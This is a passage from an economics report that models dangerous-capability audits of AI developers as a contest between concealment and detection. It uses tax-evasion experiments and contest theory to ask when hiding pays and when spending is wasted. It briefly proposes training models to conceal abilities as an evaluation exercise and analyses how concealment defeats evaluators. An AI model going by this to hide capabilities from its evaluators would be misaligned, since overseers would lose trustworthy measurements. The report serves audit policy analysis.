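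### Why an even match costs the most

Both sides' spending depends on $P(1-P)$, where $P$ is the chance that the hider is caught. This product is largest when $P$ is one half. With 100 at stake, a hider spends 25 if its chance of being caught is one half, 22.2 if it is one third, and 9 if it is 10 or 90 percent.

At 10 percent, the developer is already fairly safe, so more concealment would gain it little. At 90 percent, the evaluator's effort is so much greater than the developer's that a little more concealment hardly helps. A small percentage increase on either side changes the result most when the two efforts are equal, so that is when both sides have the most reason to spend.

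The evaluator's spending can also be counted per hidden capability. If half of the clean reports are false, the evaluator has to examine two reports for each hidden capability, and at 11.1 each that comes to 22.2. In general the two sides together spend $(V_d + V_a)P(1-P)$ for each hidden capability, so total spending per developer is

$$W = \lambda\alpha\,(V_d+V_a)\,P(1-P).$$

The most that they can spend on one hidden capability is a quarter of their combined stakes, or 50 in the example.

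Helping the weaker side therefore raises spending by making the contest more even, while helping the stronger side lowers it, as long as the stakes and the number of developers that hide stay the same. Cheaper concealment helps the developer, so its effect on spending depends partly on whether the developer was already ahead.

### When hiding pays

A developer that hides a capability gains $G$, expects to lose $V_d P$, and spends $V_d P(1-P)$ on concealment. Hiding is at least as good as disclosing if

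$$G \;\ge\; V_d P + V_d P(1-P) = V_d\,P(2-P).$$

In the example, the gain is 64 and the right-hand side is 55.6, so hiding the capability leaves a developer better off by 8.4. This confirms that every developer with the capability will hide it.

The expression $P(2-P)$ equals $1-(1-P)^2$, the chance that at least one of two independent audits catches the developer when each succeeds with probability $P$. The contest therefore costs the developer as much as it would lose, on average, if it faced two such audits and spent nothing on concealment.

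Setting the two sides of the condition equal gives the detection probability at which a developer does equally well by hiding or disclosing:

$$P^* = 1 - \sqrt{1 - \frac{G}{V_d}}.$$

With $G = 64$ and $V_d = 100$, this threshold is $1 - \sqrt{0.36} = 0.4$, so all developers hide as long as the evaluator finds fewer than 40 percent of hidden capabilities. If $G$ is larger than $V_d$, no detection probability can deter them.

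Now suppose the gain from hiding were only 51. If every developer with the capability still hid it, hiding would cost 55.6, more than the gain, so some developers would disclose instead. A clean report would then be more likely to be true, so the evaluator would put less effort into checking it, which would lower the cost of hiding. The process stops when the detection probability falls to $1 - \sqrt{0.49} = 0.3$, because hiding then costs exactly 51.

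The formula for the odds shows how suspicious the evaluator must be for this to happen. In general,

$$\mu = \frac{P^*}{1-P^*}\cdot\frac{V_d\,c_a}{V_a\,c_e}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}.$$

With $P^* = 0.3$, suspicion is $3/7$, or about 43 percent, and the hiding rate is 75 percent. Total spending is 15.8. (The formula for the evasion rate that Bayer and Sutter print in their working paper has a minus sign where the derivation requires a plus. As printed, it gives a negative rate whenever a unit of detection costs at least as much as a unit of concealment.)

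The hiding rate never falls to zero, for the same reason as in the simpler game. Distefano and Reito make the same point about honest taxpayers. A working-paper version of *A Contest with the Taxman* identifies conditions under which a government should enforce audits that make honesty the better choice, to reduce waste. That policy requires a kind of commitment that this game rules out.

### A heavier penalty in a contest

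A heavier penalty for developers had no effect on the hiding rate in the game with only "hide" and "inspect", but it does in the contest, though not always the effect a regulator would want. The table keeps the evaluator's stake at 100 and raises only the developer's (own calculation).

| Developer's stake, $V_d$ | Hiding rate | Detection probability | Spending by each hider | Spending on each clean report | Total spending, $W$ |
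|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 33% | 22.2 | 11.1 | 22.2 |
| 140 | 100% | 26% | 27.2 | 9.7 | 23.3 |
| 200 | 74% | 18% | 28.9 | 6.2 | 16.1 |
| 400 | 57% | 8% | 30.6 | 2.8 | 11.0 |

Raising the penalty from 100 to 140 is counterproductive. Every developer with the capability continues to hide it and spends more on concealment, so the evaluator finds fewer hidden capabilities. The evaluator spends less because its effort achieves less against better concealment, but total spending rises.

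When the penalty rises above about 140, some developers start to disclose. The paradox of penalties now holds only partly because the evaluator can adjust its effort. When developers have more to lose, a smaller chance of discovery is enough to deter hiding, so the evaluator needs only a small effort. The first units of effort raise the detection probability the most, so the evaluator is willing to make that effort even when it is less suspicious. The hiding rate can therefore fall without the evaluator giving up.

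But if only the penalties on developers rise, the hiding rate in this example stays above 47 percent, however large $V_d$ becomes. If the evaluator's stake also rises, deterrence is much stronger. With both stakes at 200, the hiding rate is 27 percent and total spending is 7.8.

These results depend on the formula for $P$ and on the developer calculating as the model assumes. Experiments can at least show whether people in a contest behave roughly this way.

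### An experiment with 240 students

Bayer and Sutter ran the tax contest at the University of Innsbruck in early 2004. They put 240 students in pairs, each with a taxpayer and a tax authority, and kept the pairs together for 20 paid rounds. In each round, the taxpayer had an 80 percent chance of earning 1,000 Taler, the experiment's currency, and otherwise earned nothing. Both players could choose an effort from 0 to 10, and each unit cost the taxpayer 20 Taler and the authority 40. Students had a table showing the detection probability for every combination of efforts. After each round, they learned whether a fine was due but not the other player's effort. A session took about 45 minutes, and students earned 12.30 euros on average.

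The tax rate was either 25 or 40 percent. A taxpayer caught evading had to pay the tax plus a surcharge of either 25 or 100 percent of it. This made four treatments, with 30 pairs in each. Bayer and Sutter chose the numbers so that a taxpayer who cared only about average earnings would always evade.

| Tax rate, surcharge | Evasion when income was earned | Concealment effort: predicted, observed | Detection effort: predicted, observed | Income left: predicted, observed |
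|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25% | 54% | 3, 6.9 | 1, 4.0 | 89%, 80% |
| 25%, 100% | 49% | 5, 7.2 | 2, 4.3 | 80%, 78% |
| 40%, 25% | 68% | 5, 8.0 | 2, 5.2 | 80%, 69% |
| 40%, 100% | 63% | 8, 8.0 | 3, 4.4 | 69%, 74% |

Income left is the share that the two players did not spend on the contest. Bayer and Sutter report higher observed figures than the table does, from 80 to 87 percent. Their earnings data match those figures only if income includes the fixed wage of 450 Taler per round that they paid to the tax authorities, and their predictions leave that wage out. To be comparable with the predictions, the observed figures in the table use taxpayers' income alone (own calculation). On either basis, players wasted the least with the low tax and the small surcharge, and the most with the high tax and the small surcharge.

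A higher tax rate significantly increased evasion, concealment effort and waste. It also increased detection effort, but this increase was significant only in the last ten rounds. The size of the surcharge had no significant effect on the average of any of these measures. Evasion rates were around 60 percent in all four treatments during the first five rounds and diverged only as students gained experience.

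Most players spent too much. Given how often taxpayers evaded and how well they concealed it, the most profitable detection effort was 2.3 in the treatment with the high tax and the large surcharge, and below 0.6 in the other three. Authorities chose between 4 and 5.2. With the low tax and the small surcharge, they spent 2.4 Taler for each Taler of tax and fines that they recovered. In the treatment most favourable to them, they roughly broke even. Some auditing may still have been worthwhile, because taxpayers who were never caught might have evaded more and spent less on concealment.

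Taxpayers who evaded also made more effort than was profitable, except with the high tax and the large surcharge, where their effort was close to the most profitable level. On average, taxpayers earned less than they would have by declaring everything. Bayer and Sutter suggest that taxpayers thought of their gross income as already theirs and fought too hard to avoid losing any of it. This doesn't explain why many were often honest and 2.5 percent always were, which Bayer and Sutter attribute to moral scruples. They present both explanations as after-the-fact interpretations that the experiment was not designed to test.

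The authorities proved evasion in 390 of 1,121 cases. Being caught did not make taxpayers noticeably more honest the next time they earned an income. Those who went on evading increased their concealment effort in about 70 percent of cases. But the authorities usually reduced their effort the next time the same taxpayer declared nothing, as if the fine had made the taxpayer more honest.

This may explain why earlier studies disagreed. Laboratory experiments had usually found that people became more honest after being audited or caught, while studies of real tax data had found hardly any such effect. In the earlier experiments, participants who wanted to avoid being caught again had to be honest. Real taxpayers can also respond by hiding their income better, as many of the students in Innsbruck did.

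### Why did fines have so little effect?

According to the theory, the larger surcharge should have raised concealment effort from 3 to 5 with the low tax and from 5 to 8 with the high tax, but observed effort hardly changed. Bayer and Sutter point out that a larger fine has two opposite effects when people do not always evade. It increases the amount at stake for both sides, but it also deters some evasion, which reduces concealment and the need to audit.

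The second effect should have been strong among students who had even slight scruples. Under the formula for hiding, evaders facing the large surcharge have an advantage of only about 5 Taler per round at the low tax rate and 8 at the high one (own calculation). With the small surcharge, the advantage is 97 and 155. Yet the larger surcharge reduced evasion by only about 5 percentage points at each tax rate, and the difference was not statistically significant. With 30 pairs in each treatment, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of that size.

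The limit on effort may also have hidden part of the effect. With the high tax and the small surcharge, 52 percent of evaders' choices were already at the maximum of 10, so a larger fine could not have raised those efforts.

### From students to AI companies

Bayer and Sutter argue that researchers can hardly measure concealment costs in real life, because people who spend money on breaking the law are unlikely to say so, and a government cannot assign different tax rates at random to otherwise similar citizens. Researchers studying AI developers face both problems too. Bayer and Sutter's laboratory experiment avoided them, because they could see every unit of effort and be confident that differences between the treatments caused the differences in behaviour.

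However, the amounts that students spent are not evidence of what developers spend. The students knew the price of effort, the share of taxpayers with income, and the exact chance of detection for any pair of efforts. A developer and an evaluator have to guess all of these. A student could also decide to cheat alone and in a few seconds, while a company needs many employees to cooperate and keep quiet, as Volkswagen did. Some of those employees may object or talk to outsiders. But each person may feel less guilty about a decision that is spread across a large organisation, so developers may be less honest than the students were.

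Companies may be closer to the theory in other ways. The theory assumes that players care only about average payoffs, which Distefano and Reito consider suitable for large firms with several businesses, because a loss in one has little effect on the whole. This fits a technology conglomerate better than a developer whose income depends on a few models. Professional evaluators can also learn from records of many audits, so they might overspend less than the students in Innsbruck, who played for less than an hour. But an institute that has to use up a fixed budget has no particular reason to spend less.

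The effect of the tax rate is the result most likely to matter for AI policy. A high tax rate corresponds to expensive duties for a developer that reports a dangerous capability. In the experiment, a higher tax rate also raised the payment for being caught, which was a multiple of the tax. Two treatments separate these effects. One combined a low tax with a large surcharge, and the other a high tax with a small surcharge. A taxpayer who was caught paid 500 Taler in both, but evading saved 250 Taler with the low tax and 400 with the high tax. The theory predicts the same efforts in both treatments, but evasion was 68 percent with the high tax and 49 percent with the low tax, and the pattern of concealment efforts also differed significantly. If developers react in the same way, more expensive duties would lead more of them to hide their capabilities even if the penalty for being caught stayed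 the same.

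## Does cheaper concealment raise or lower total spending?

Cheaper concealment can raise or lower total spending. As long as some developers with the capability still disclose it, cheaper concealment leads more of them to hide it, and total spending rises. Once all of them hide it, cheaper concealment raises spending if the evaluator finds more than half of the hidden capabilities, because the contest becomes more even. If the evaluator finds fewer than half, it responds by searching less, and spending falls. An evaluator that commits to deterring all hiding always has to spend more when concealment gets cheaper.

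Bayer and Sutter's experiment kept the price of effort constant, so it did not test cheaper concealment. The results below are this report's own calculations from an extension of their model.

### While some developers still disclose

Suppose a unit of concealment costs 4, a unit of audit effort costs 1, and the other numbers are the same as before. One in five developers with the capability hides it. The evaluator finds 40 percent of the hidden capabilities, which is the break-even detection probability $P^*$.

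If the price of concealment halved to 2 and the hiding rate stayed at 20 percent, the detection probability would drop to 25 percent. Hiding would then cost a developer about 44 in concealment and expected losses, for a gain of 64, so more developers would hide. Clean reports would become less trustworthy, and the evaluator would search harder. Hiding and searching would both increase until the detection probability returned to 40 percent, at which point half of the developers with the capability would be hiding it.

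When concealment gets cheaper, each hider still spends $V_dP^*(1-P^*) = 24$, which now buys 12 units of concealment instead of 6. The evaluator doubles its effort on each clean report from 4 to 8. Total spending rises from 4.8 to 12 because there are more hiders.

When stakes are equal, cheaper concealment does not change total spending in the game where the only options are "hide" and "inspect" and each hider pays a fixed amount. In the contest, hiders buy more concealment when it is cheaper, and others start hiding too.

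### After every developer hides

The last developer with the capability starts to hide when the price of concealment falls to

$$c_e = \frac{c_a}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{V_d}{V_a}\cdot\frac{P^*}{1-P^*},$$

which is 4/3 in the example. Below this price the evaluator's suspicion cannot rise any further, because half of all developers have the capability and all of them already hide it. The detection probability then has to fall, and with $\alpha = 1$ the formula for total spending becomes

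$$W = \lambda\,(V_d+V_a)\,P(1-P).$$

The table shows both stages. Its last column gives the cost of deterring all hiding for an evaluator that can commit.

| Price of concealment, $c_e$ | Hiding rate | Detection probability | Total spending, $W$ | Share of all developers that hide and escape detection | Spending with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 40% | 4.8 | 6% | 2 |
| 2 | 50% | 40% | 12 | 15% | 4 |
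| 4/3 | 100% | 40% | 24 | 30% | 6 |
| 1 | 100% | 33% | 22.2 | 33% | 8 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 20% | 16 | 40% | 16 |
| 0.25 | 100% | 11% | 9.9 | 44% | 32 |

As the price of concealment falls below 4/3, total spending falls because the evaluator searches less and less. At a price of 1, each hider buys 22.2 units of concealment and the evaluator puts 11.1 units of effort into each clean report. If the price drops to 0.5 and hiders increase their concealment to 32 units, the last of those 11.1 units of effort costs 1 but returns only 0.86, so the evaluator cuts its effort, eventually to 8. Hiders don't need to spend as much against a weaker search, so their spending falls from 22.2 to 16 each, even though they buy more concealment.

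In this example, the evaluator is never ahead while everyone hides, because that requires a gain from hiding of more than three quarters of $V_d$. Developers then hide even when the evaluator will probably find them out. With $G = 90$, every developer with the capability hides once the price falls to about 4.3. At that price, the evaluator finds 68 percent of what they hide, and total spending is 21.6. As the price falls to 2, the detection probability falls to one half and total spending rises to 25. Below 2, the evaluator falls behind, and total spending falls to 22.2 at a price of 1.

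The hiding rate, detection probability and total spending depend only on the ratio between the price of concealment and the price of auditing. If a new technique or cheaper computing power halved both prices, each side would double its effort, and all three would stay the same.

Bayer and Sutter's experiment gives some evidence on whether real evaluators give up. The tax authorities were the weaker side because a unit of effort cost them twice as much as it cost the taxpayers. With the low tax rate, they made no effort in about a third of the cases where the taxpayer declared nothing, although they overspent on average. Pairs with more concealment also tended to have more detection effort (correlation 0.25). We can't tell from that correlation who was responding to whom, and the theory predicts that the stronger side, here the taxpayer, will respond to heavier auditing with more concealment.

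Suppose an evaluator had a fixed budget and always put 12 units of effort into each clean report, the same effort as at the peak of the table. Total spending would still fall as concealment became cheaper, but only from 24 to 19.2 at a price of 0.25, because only the developers would cut back. The evaluator would find 17 percent of the hidden capabilities instead of 11 percent.

### Uneven rivals in contest theory

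*Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2013) reviews economic models in which unequal rivals spend money competing for a prize, such as a government licence. It separates a rival's strength (how much its effort achieves) from its motivation (how much it values the prize). In one of these models, from the 1990s, Kyung Baik found that more strength can make up for less motivation. Likewise, in an audit, an evaluator with half as much to gain from a discovery does just as well if concealment costs twice as much.

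Another economist, Nti, showed that rivals may make less effort when they value the prize differently. For a contest organiser who wants as much effort as possible, Nti suggested discounting the effort of the rival who values the prize more. Chowdhury, Esteve-González and Mukherjee (2023), in *Heterogeneity, leveling the playing field, and affirmative action in contests*, mention similar rules in sport, such as handicaps for top golfers and extra weights for favourite horses. Most of the work they survey assumes that more effort is better, but they note that this is highly questionable when the effort is linked to corruption or wastes resources. Anyone who wants to keep total spending on an audit contest low would avoid an even match, because it encourages both sides to make more effort.

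However, evenly matched rivals do not make the most effort in every contest. Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, examine the common belief that a weaker rival gets discouraged and a stronger one then makes less effort. They find no robust theoretical basis for this belief in contests where both sides choose their effort once. The ratio formula fits the belief exactly, but they know of no other widely used contest that does, apart from a close variant.

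Drugov and Ryvkin also give an example in which an uneven match raises total effort. Luck affects both rivals' results, and an advantage makes one rival's effort count for more and the other's for less. Total effort is 2 when the rivals are equal and 2.5 when one has twice the advantage of the other, because the stronger rival increases its effort by more than the weaker one reduces its own. Whether an even match produces the most total effort therefore depends on the detection formula.

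The answer also depends on whether we count money or work, because more engineers may be working on concealment even as total spending falls. In the example, lowering the price of concealment from 4/3 to 0.25 cuts total spending from 24 to 9.9 but raises the two sides' combined effort from 21 to 24.7 units per developer.

### An evaluator that commits

Suppose the evaluator announces its audit effort $A$ in advance and developers believe it. A developer that hides then chooses its concealment so that the chance of discovery is $\sqrt{c_eA/V_d}$. Hiding stops paying when this chance reaches $P^*$, so the evaluator needs an effort of $V_dP^{*2}/c_e$ on each clean report. Every developer with the capability discloses it, which leaves clean reports only from the share $1-\lambda$ that has nothing to hide. The cost per developer is

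$$(1-\lambda)\,\frac{c_a V_d P^{*2}}{c_e}.$$

In the example this is $8/c_e$, so it doubles whenever the price of concealment halves.

When only some developers would hide without commitment, an evaluator that commits doesn't have to put more effort into each clean report than it otherwise would. At a price of 2, it puts in 8 units per clean report either way. Commitment still cuts total spending from 12 to 4, because no developer pays for concealment and the evaluator has fewer clean reports to check.

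When every developer would hide without commitment, deterring them takes much more effort than the evaluator would otherwise choose. At a concealment price of 0.5, the evaluator must put 32 units of effort into each clean report instead of 8, and the saving in concealment only just makes up for this. At 0.25, it must put in 64 units instead of 4.9, and commitment costs more than three times as much as letting everyone hide.

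An evaluator that can commit may also prefer not to deter anyone. Dixit (1987) found in *Strategic Behavior in Contests* that a favourite, the side more likely to win, commits to more effort than it otherwise would, and an underdog commits to less. At a price of 1, the evaluator is the underdog because it finds only one hidden capability in three. If it gains only from discoveries, it does best by announcing an effort of 6.25 on each clean report, down from 11.1 (own calculation). It then finds only a quarter of the hidden capabilities, but developers also put less effort into concealment, and the evaluator comes out slightly ahead. All developers with the capability still hide it, and deterring them would take an effort of 16 and leave the evaluator nothing to discover.

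A favourite would do the opposite. With $G = 95$ and a price of 3, an evaluator that gains only from discoveries would raise its effort from 12 to 18.75, and total spending would rise from 24 to 28.1 (own calculation). *Favorites and Underdogs* (Shogren and Baik, 1992) reports an experiment with this pattern, in which favourites who moved first made more effort than the theory without commitment predicts, and the two sides together spent significantly more.

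*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) studies commitment without a contest: a firm scores applicants and announces how often it will check each claim. In the paper's example, a rejected loan applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or invent assets at a cost of 0.2. Being caught leaves the applicant 2 worse off than being accepted. If the lender detects 5 percent of false claims, lying costs 0.3 on average and the applicant lies. If it detects 40 percent, lying costs 1.0 and the applicant earns the credential. The break-even rate is 20 percent, and it would rise to 25 percent if inventing assets cost 0.1 (own calculation).

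Cheaper faking again requires more checking. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti conclude that a firm should check just enough to make lying unprofitable, even if it can afford more. They also find that when people differ in how much they would lose if caught, the best uniform audit deters only some of them. AI developers probably differ in this way too, so an evaluator might sensibly aim for less than the complete deterrence assumed in the table.

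### Unequal stakes and rare capabilities

The next table keeps the developer's stake at 100 and changes the evaluator's (own calculation).

| Price of concealment, $c_e$ | $W$ with $V_a = 50$ | $W$ with $V_a = 100$ | $W$ with $V_a = 200$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.0 | 4.8 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 12.0 | 7.2 |
| 1 | 12.0 | 22.2 | 18.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 16.0 | 33.3 |
| 0.25 | 4.2 | 9.9 | 24.0 |

As concealment gets cheaper, total spending rises and then falls in every column. The peak comes at a lower price when the evaluator has more at stake, because such an evaluator keeps some developers honest at lower prices. Cutting the price from 2 to 1, for example, lowers total spending if the evaluator's stake is 50 but raises it if the stake is 100 or 200.

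The effect of a lower price similarly depends on how common the capability is. If only one developer in ten has it, the evaluator has little reason to search any particular clean report, and all developers with the capability hide it once the price is below about 6.7. A drop in price from 4 to 2 then lowers total spending from 4.1 to 2.8, whereas in the main example it raises spending from 4.8 to 12. Distefano and Reito find the same effect in tax evasion. When a taxpayer is less likely to have had any income, the tax agency searches less and evasion becomes more attractive. They suggest that this helps lawyers and doctors in private practice, whose earnings are uncertain.

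### A more decisive contest

In some contests a small advantage in effort makes a large difference to the result. Economists represent this by raising each side's effort to a power $r$:

$$P = \frac{A^r}{A^r+E^r}.$$

Setting $r = 1$ gives the formula used so far. With $r = 1.25$, total spending rises from 12.8 at a price of 2 to a peak of 28.6 at a price of about 1.24, then falls to 20.9 at a price of 0.7 (own calculation). The rule about who is ahead still holds, but both sides spend more at the peak than with $r = 1$, and spending falls more steeply after it.

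Below a price of about 0.66, the evaluator would lose money on average by auditing, so it would do better to stop. But if it stopped, hiders would have no reason to pay for concealment, and a cheap audit would then find everything. Both sides therefore have to vary their effort unpredictably, as the inspector and the firm did with the two rooms.

### Audits that work without concealment

Under the ratio formula, even the smallest audit is certain to succeed against a developer that conceals nothing. To avoid this, Distefano and Reito let both efforts run from 0 to 1 and, in a numerical example, use

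$$P = a(1-e),$$

where $a$ is audit effort and $e$ is concealment effort. Without concealment, the evaluator succeeds with probability $a$. Each further unit of effort costs more than the last, with total costs of $c_e e^2/2$ for the developer and $c_a a^2/2$ for the evaluator.

Suppose that every developer with the capability hides it and that both stakes equal $V$. Each side raises its effort until the next unit is no longer worth its cost, which gives

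$$c_e e = Va, \qquad c_a a = \lambda V(1-e).$$

Spending per developer is then $\lambda Vae/2$ on concealment and $\lambda Va(1-e)/2$ on audits, which add up to

$$W = \frac{\lambda V a}{2}.$$

Total spending is therefore proportional to audit effort. Cheaper concealment always reduces audit effort, so it also lowers total spending (own calculation). The table uses $c_a = 100$, which keeps both efforts between 0 and 1, so its prices are not comparable with the earlier ones.

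| Price of concealment, $c_e$ | Concealment effort | Audit effort | Detection probability | Concealment spending | Audit spending | Total, $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 32% | 2.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 22% | 2.8 | 5.6 | 8.3 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 13% | 3.1 | 3.1 | 6.3 |
| 25 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 6% | 2.8 | 1.4 | 4.2 |

The difference comes from how the evaluator reacts to concealment. Under the ratio formula, an evaluator that is ahead responds to more concealment by searching harder, and only an evaluator that is behind cuts back. Under $P = a(1-e)$, concealment always reduces what each unit of audit effort achieves, so the evaluator cuts back whether it is ahead or behind. Distefano and Reito describe this as a game where the evader responds to more auditing with more concealment, but the agency responds to more concealment with less auditing. Rising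 costs don't explain the difference, because the ratio formula gives the same rule about who is ahead when costs rise in this way.

The result has two limits. If the developer has more than twice as much at stake as the evaluator, cheaper concealment can raise total spending while concealment is still expensive. And if some developers still disclose, cheaper concealment leads more of them to hide, as it does under the ratio formula. With $G = 20$, for example, total spending rises from 1.6 to 6.6 as the price falls from 200 to 55. The last developer starts to hide at 55, and total spending falls as the price drops further.

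Both formulas rest on extreme assumptions about AI audits. Under the ratio formula, a large enough audit can overcome any concealment, while under $P = a(1-e)$, complete concealment makes every audit fail. But in both, spending rises as hiding spreads and falls when concealment becomes very cheap. Their results differ only for an evaluator that is ahead when everyone hides.

### When lower spending means that hiding has won

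Total spending can fall even as more developers conceal a capability successfully. In the main example, as the price of concealment drops from 4/3 to 0.25, total spending falls by more than half, while the share of all developers that hide a capability and escape detection rises from 30 to 44 percent. After costs and expected losses, a developer with the capability gains nothing from hiding it at the higher price but gains 43 at the lower one.

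The same total spending can occur with very different rates of successful concealment. Total spending is 4.8 both when the price of concealment is 4 and when it is about 0.11. But the share of all developers that hide successfully rises from 6 percent at the higher price to 47 percent at the lower one, which is nearly every developer that has the capability.

Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues point out a similar problem in competitions for a prize. Sometimes the rival who values the prize less wins, which is also a loss. When they add this loss to the money spent, the largest possible total is the same whether rivals value the prize equally or differently, although economists usually say that rivals waste less when they value it differently.

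### What would one have to measure?

To predict the effect of cheaper concealment on AI audits, researchers would need to know several things:

- Whether some developers with a dangerous capability disclose it. OpenAI's announcement about Astra suggests that some do, which would put AI in the range where cheaper concealment raises spending. But companies differ in what they gain from hiding, so one disclosure says little about the others.
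- How often evaluators find a capability that someone has hidden. Researchers can test this by training a model to conceal a known ability and asking evaluators to find it. The result would apply to real audits only if the people hiding the ability worked as hard at it as a developer would.
- What concealment costs compared with detection. The same exercises could record each side's staff time and computing power, since only the ratio of the two prices matters.
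- How the detection probability changes with effort, including when nobody conceals anything. This would help to choose between the ratio formula and $P = a(1-e)$.
- How evaluators react when they stop finding things. Budgets and staffing after a series of clean audits would show whether they cut back, keep going because their funding is fixed, or follow a plan they announced in advance.
- What developers gain from hiding compared with what they would lose if caught. Outsiders would have to estimate the cost of delays and safeguards, and also the fines, lost customers and damaged reputation that might follow a discovery.

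The last of these is probably the hardest to measure, because developers may have reason to misstate their costs. Exercises with planted capabilities avoid that problem, but they measure only how well evaluators find hidden capabilities, not how many developers are hiding them.

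## When is the spending wasted?

Spending is wasted if another arrangement would give the same or a better result for less money. Anyone who claims waste therefore has to name the alternative, such as both sides spending less, no auditing at all, or an authority changing the penalties. Total spending is a poor measure of waste because it can fall while more developers hide successfully.

*Detection Avoidance* (Sanchirico, 2006), a law review article on how offenders cover their tracks, argues that society should count the private cost of concealment just as it counts the public cost of policing, because both take people and money away from productive work. Some of the loss from concealment never shows up in any accounts. Employees who fear that their notes could become evidence stop writing things down, including harmless things, and later forget what they agreed to do. *Endogenous Inspectability*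 (Heyes, 1994) mentions extensive anecdotal evidence that firms made their activities harder for environmental inspectors to check, but we can't work out from anecdotes how much the firms spent.

Sanchirico guesses that a successful liar works at least one hour for every hour the lie detector works, because the liar has to find and fix every inconsistency before the detector finds it. Similarly, in the contest, developers as a group spend exactly as much money on concealment as the evaluator spends on audits if the stakes are equal, so a budget that lists only the audits includes just half of the total spending.

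### If both sides spent half as much

When every developer with the capability hides it, as happens at a concealment price of 1, developers and evaluators could both halve their efforts and the detection probability would stay at one third, so half of the spending is wasted. The ratio formula gives the same result however many times they halve their efforts, but a real evaluator couldn't find one in three hidden capabilities with almost no work.

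The same cut has a different effect when some developers disclose, because it leads them to hide instead (own calculation). At a concealment price of 2, half of the developers with the capability hide it. Each of them gains 64 from hiding, which is exactly offset by an expected loss of 40 and concealment spending of 24. If both sides halved their efforts, the expected loss would still be 40, but concealment spending would fall to 12. Hiding would then cost 52 for a gain of 64, so the other half would start hiding too. Total spending would fall only from 12 to 10, and the share of all developers that hide successfully would double from 15 to 30 percent.

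The cost of concealment helped keep those developers honest. As Sanchirico points out, an offender hardly cares whether a dollar is spent on a fine or on avoiding one. Concealment weakens deterrence by making discovery less likely, but its cost partly offsets this.

Neither side will cut its spending alone. If effort costs 1 per unit and both sides halve their spending, an extra unit would gain either side about 2, so both would go back to spending more. Countries in an arms race sometimes solve this problem with a treaty, but a developer can hardly sign an agreement to limit its concealment, because signing would reveal that it has something to conceal.

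### How much harm would justify the audits?

The alternative might also be no audits at all. Every developer with the capability would then hide it, and none would need to pay for concealment. Let $H$ now be the harm to society from each capability that stays hidden. Without audits, the harm per developer is $\lambda H$. With audits, society pays $W$ and still suffers harm from the developers that hide successfully. Auditing repays its cost if

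$$H > \frac{W}{\lambda\,[1-\alpha(1-P)]}.$$

The denominator is the share of all developers whose capability is disclosed or discovered. The table applies the formula to the main example (own calculation). It leaves out $G$ and treats the stakes as transfers, meaning one party gains what another loses.

| Price of concealment, $c_e$ | Total spending, $W$ | Capabilities that come to light, per 100 developers | Break-even harm | Break-even harm with commitment |
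|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.8 | 44 | 11 | 4 |
| 2 | 12 | 35 | 34 | 8 |
| 4/3 | 24 | 20 | 120 | 12 |
| 1 | 22.2 | 17 | 133 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 10 | 160 | 32 |

As the price of concealment falls from 4/3 to 0.5, total spending drops by a third, but the harm needed to justify it rises from 120 to 160 because the money achieves less. Once every developer hides, the break-even harm equals $(V_d+V_a)(1-P)$, which approaches 200, the sum of the two stakes, as the chance of detection approaches zero.

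The largest jump comes between prices of 2 and 4/3, where developers stop disclosing. At a price of 4, developers disclose 40 of the 44 capabilities that come to light, and the evaluator finds the other 4. The audits at this price are the best value in the table, but dividing total spending by the evaluator's discoveries alone gives 120 for each one, which could make them look like poor value.

An evaluator may also run audits that leave society worse off, even if it cares about harm exactly as much as society does. Suppose $H$ and $V_a$ are both 100 and concealment costs 1. Audits cost the evaluator 11.1 per developer and prevent harm worth 16.7, so it goes ahead. But developers respond by spending another 11.1 on concealment, which the evaluator ignores because it doesn't pay for it. The total cost is then 22.2, which is more than the harm prevented.

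Leaving out $G$ makes auditing look cheaper than it is. Once a capability is disclosed or discovered, the developer has to pay for safeguards and delay its product. If all of this were a loss to society, each break-even figure would rise by 64. The true increase is probably smaller, because rivals gain some of what the developer loses. The table also assumes that disclosure or discovery prevents all of the harm. If safeguards prevent only half of it, the harm needed to justify the audits doubles.

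### Is the largest fine the best one?

In the economic theory Becker started, a fine costs society nothing because it only moves money between parties. An authority can therefore keep the same deterrence for less money by raising the fine and checking less often. *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections* restates this argument for making fines as large as possible.

Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, shows that the largest fine is not necessarily the best when offenders can pay to make being caught less likely. A larger fine gives them a reason to pay more, and society bears that cost. In one example from the contest, raising the developer's stake from 100 to 140 deterred nobody and increased total spending.

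Whether the spending is wasted depends partly on whose spending the authority counts. *On Punishment Severity and Crime Rates* (Friehe and Miceli, 2016) builds on Malik's model, with offenders choosing how much effort to put into avoidance while the authority chooses how much to put into enforcement. If policymakers count only the harm from crime and the cost of enforcement, the largest fine is always best. If they also count what offenders gain from crime and spend on avoidance, a smaller fine may be better. A government that looked only at its own audit budget could therefore choose a penalty that wastes a great deal of developers' money.

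Advance notice may also matter. *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections* concludes that the largest fine is best for surprise inspections, but a smaller one may be better for announced ones. An announcement gives an offender time to cover up. Evaluators usually arrange AI audits with the developer in advance, so these audits are more like announced inspections.

### A limit to what penalties can do

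When every developer hides, there is a limit to how expensive a penalty on developers can make hiding (own calculation). The odds of detection are then

$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{\lambda V_a c_e}{V_d c_a}.$$

Since $P$ is always smaller than the odds, the developer's expected loss $V_dP$ is smaller than $\lambda V_ac_e/c_a$. Its concealment spending, $V_dP(1-P)$, is smaller still. Together they come to less than

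$$\frac{2\lambda V_a c_e}{c_a},$$

and $V_d$ does not appear in this expression. At a concealment price of 0.5, the limit is 50. The gain from hiding is 64, so no penalty on developers, however large, can stop all of them from hiding.

| Developer's stake, $V_d$ | Detection probability | Expected loss | Concealment spending | Cost of hiding | Total spending, $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 20.0 | 16.0 | 36.0 | 16.0 |
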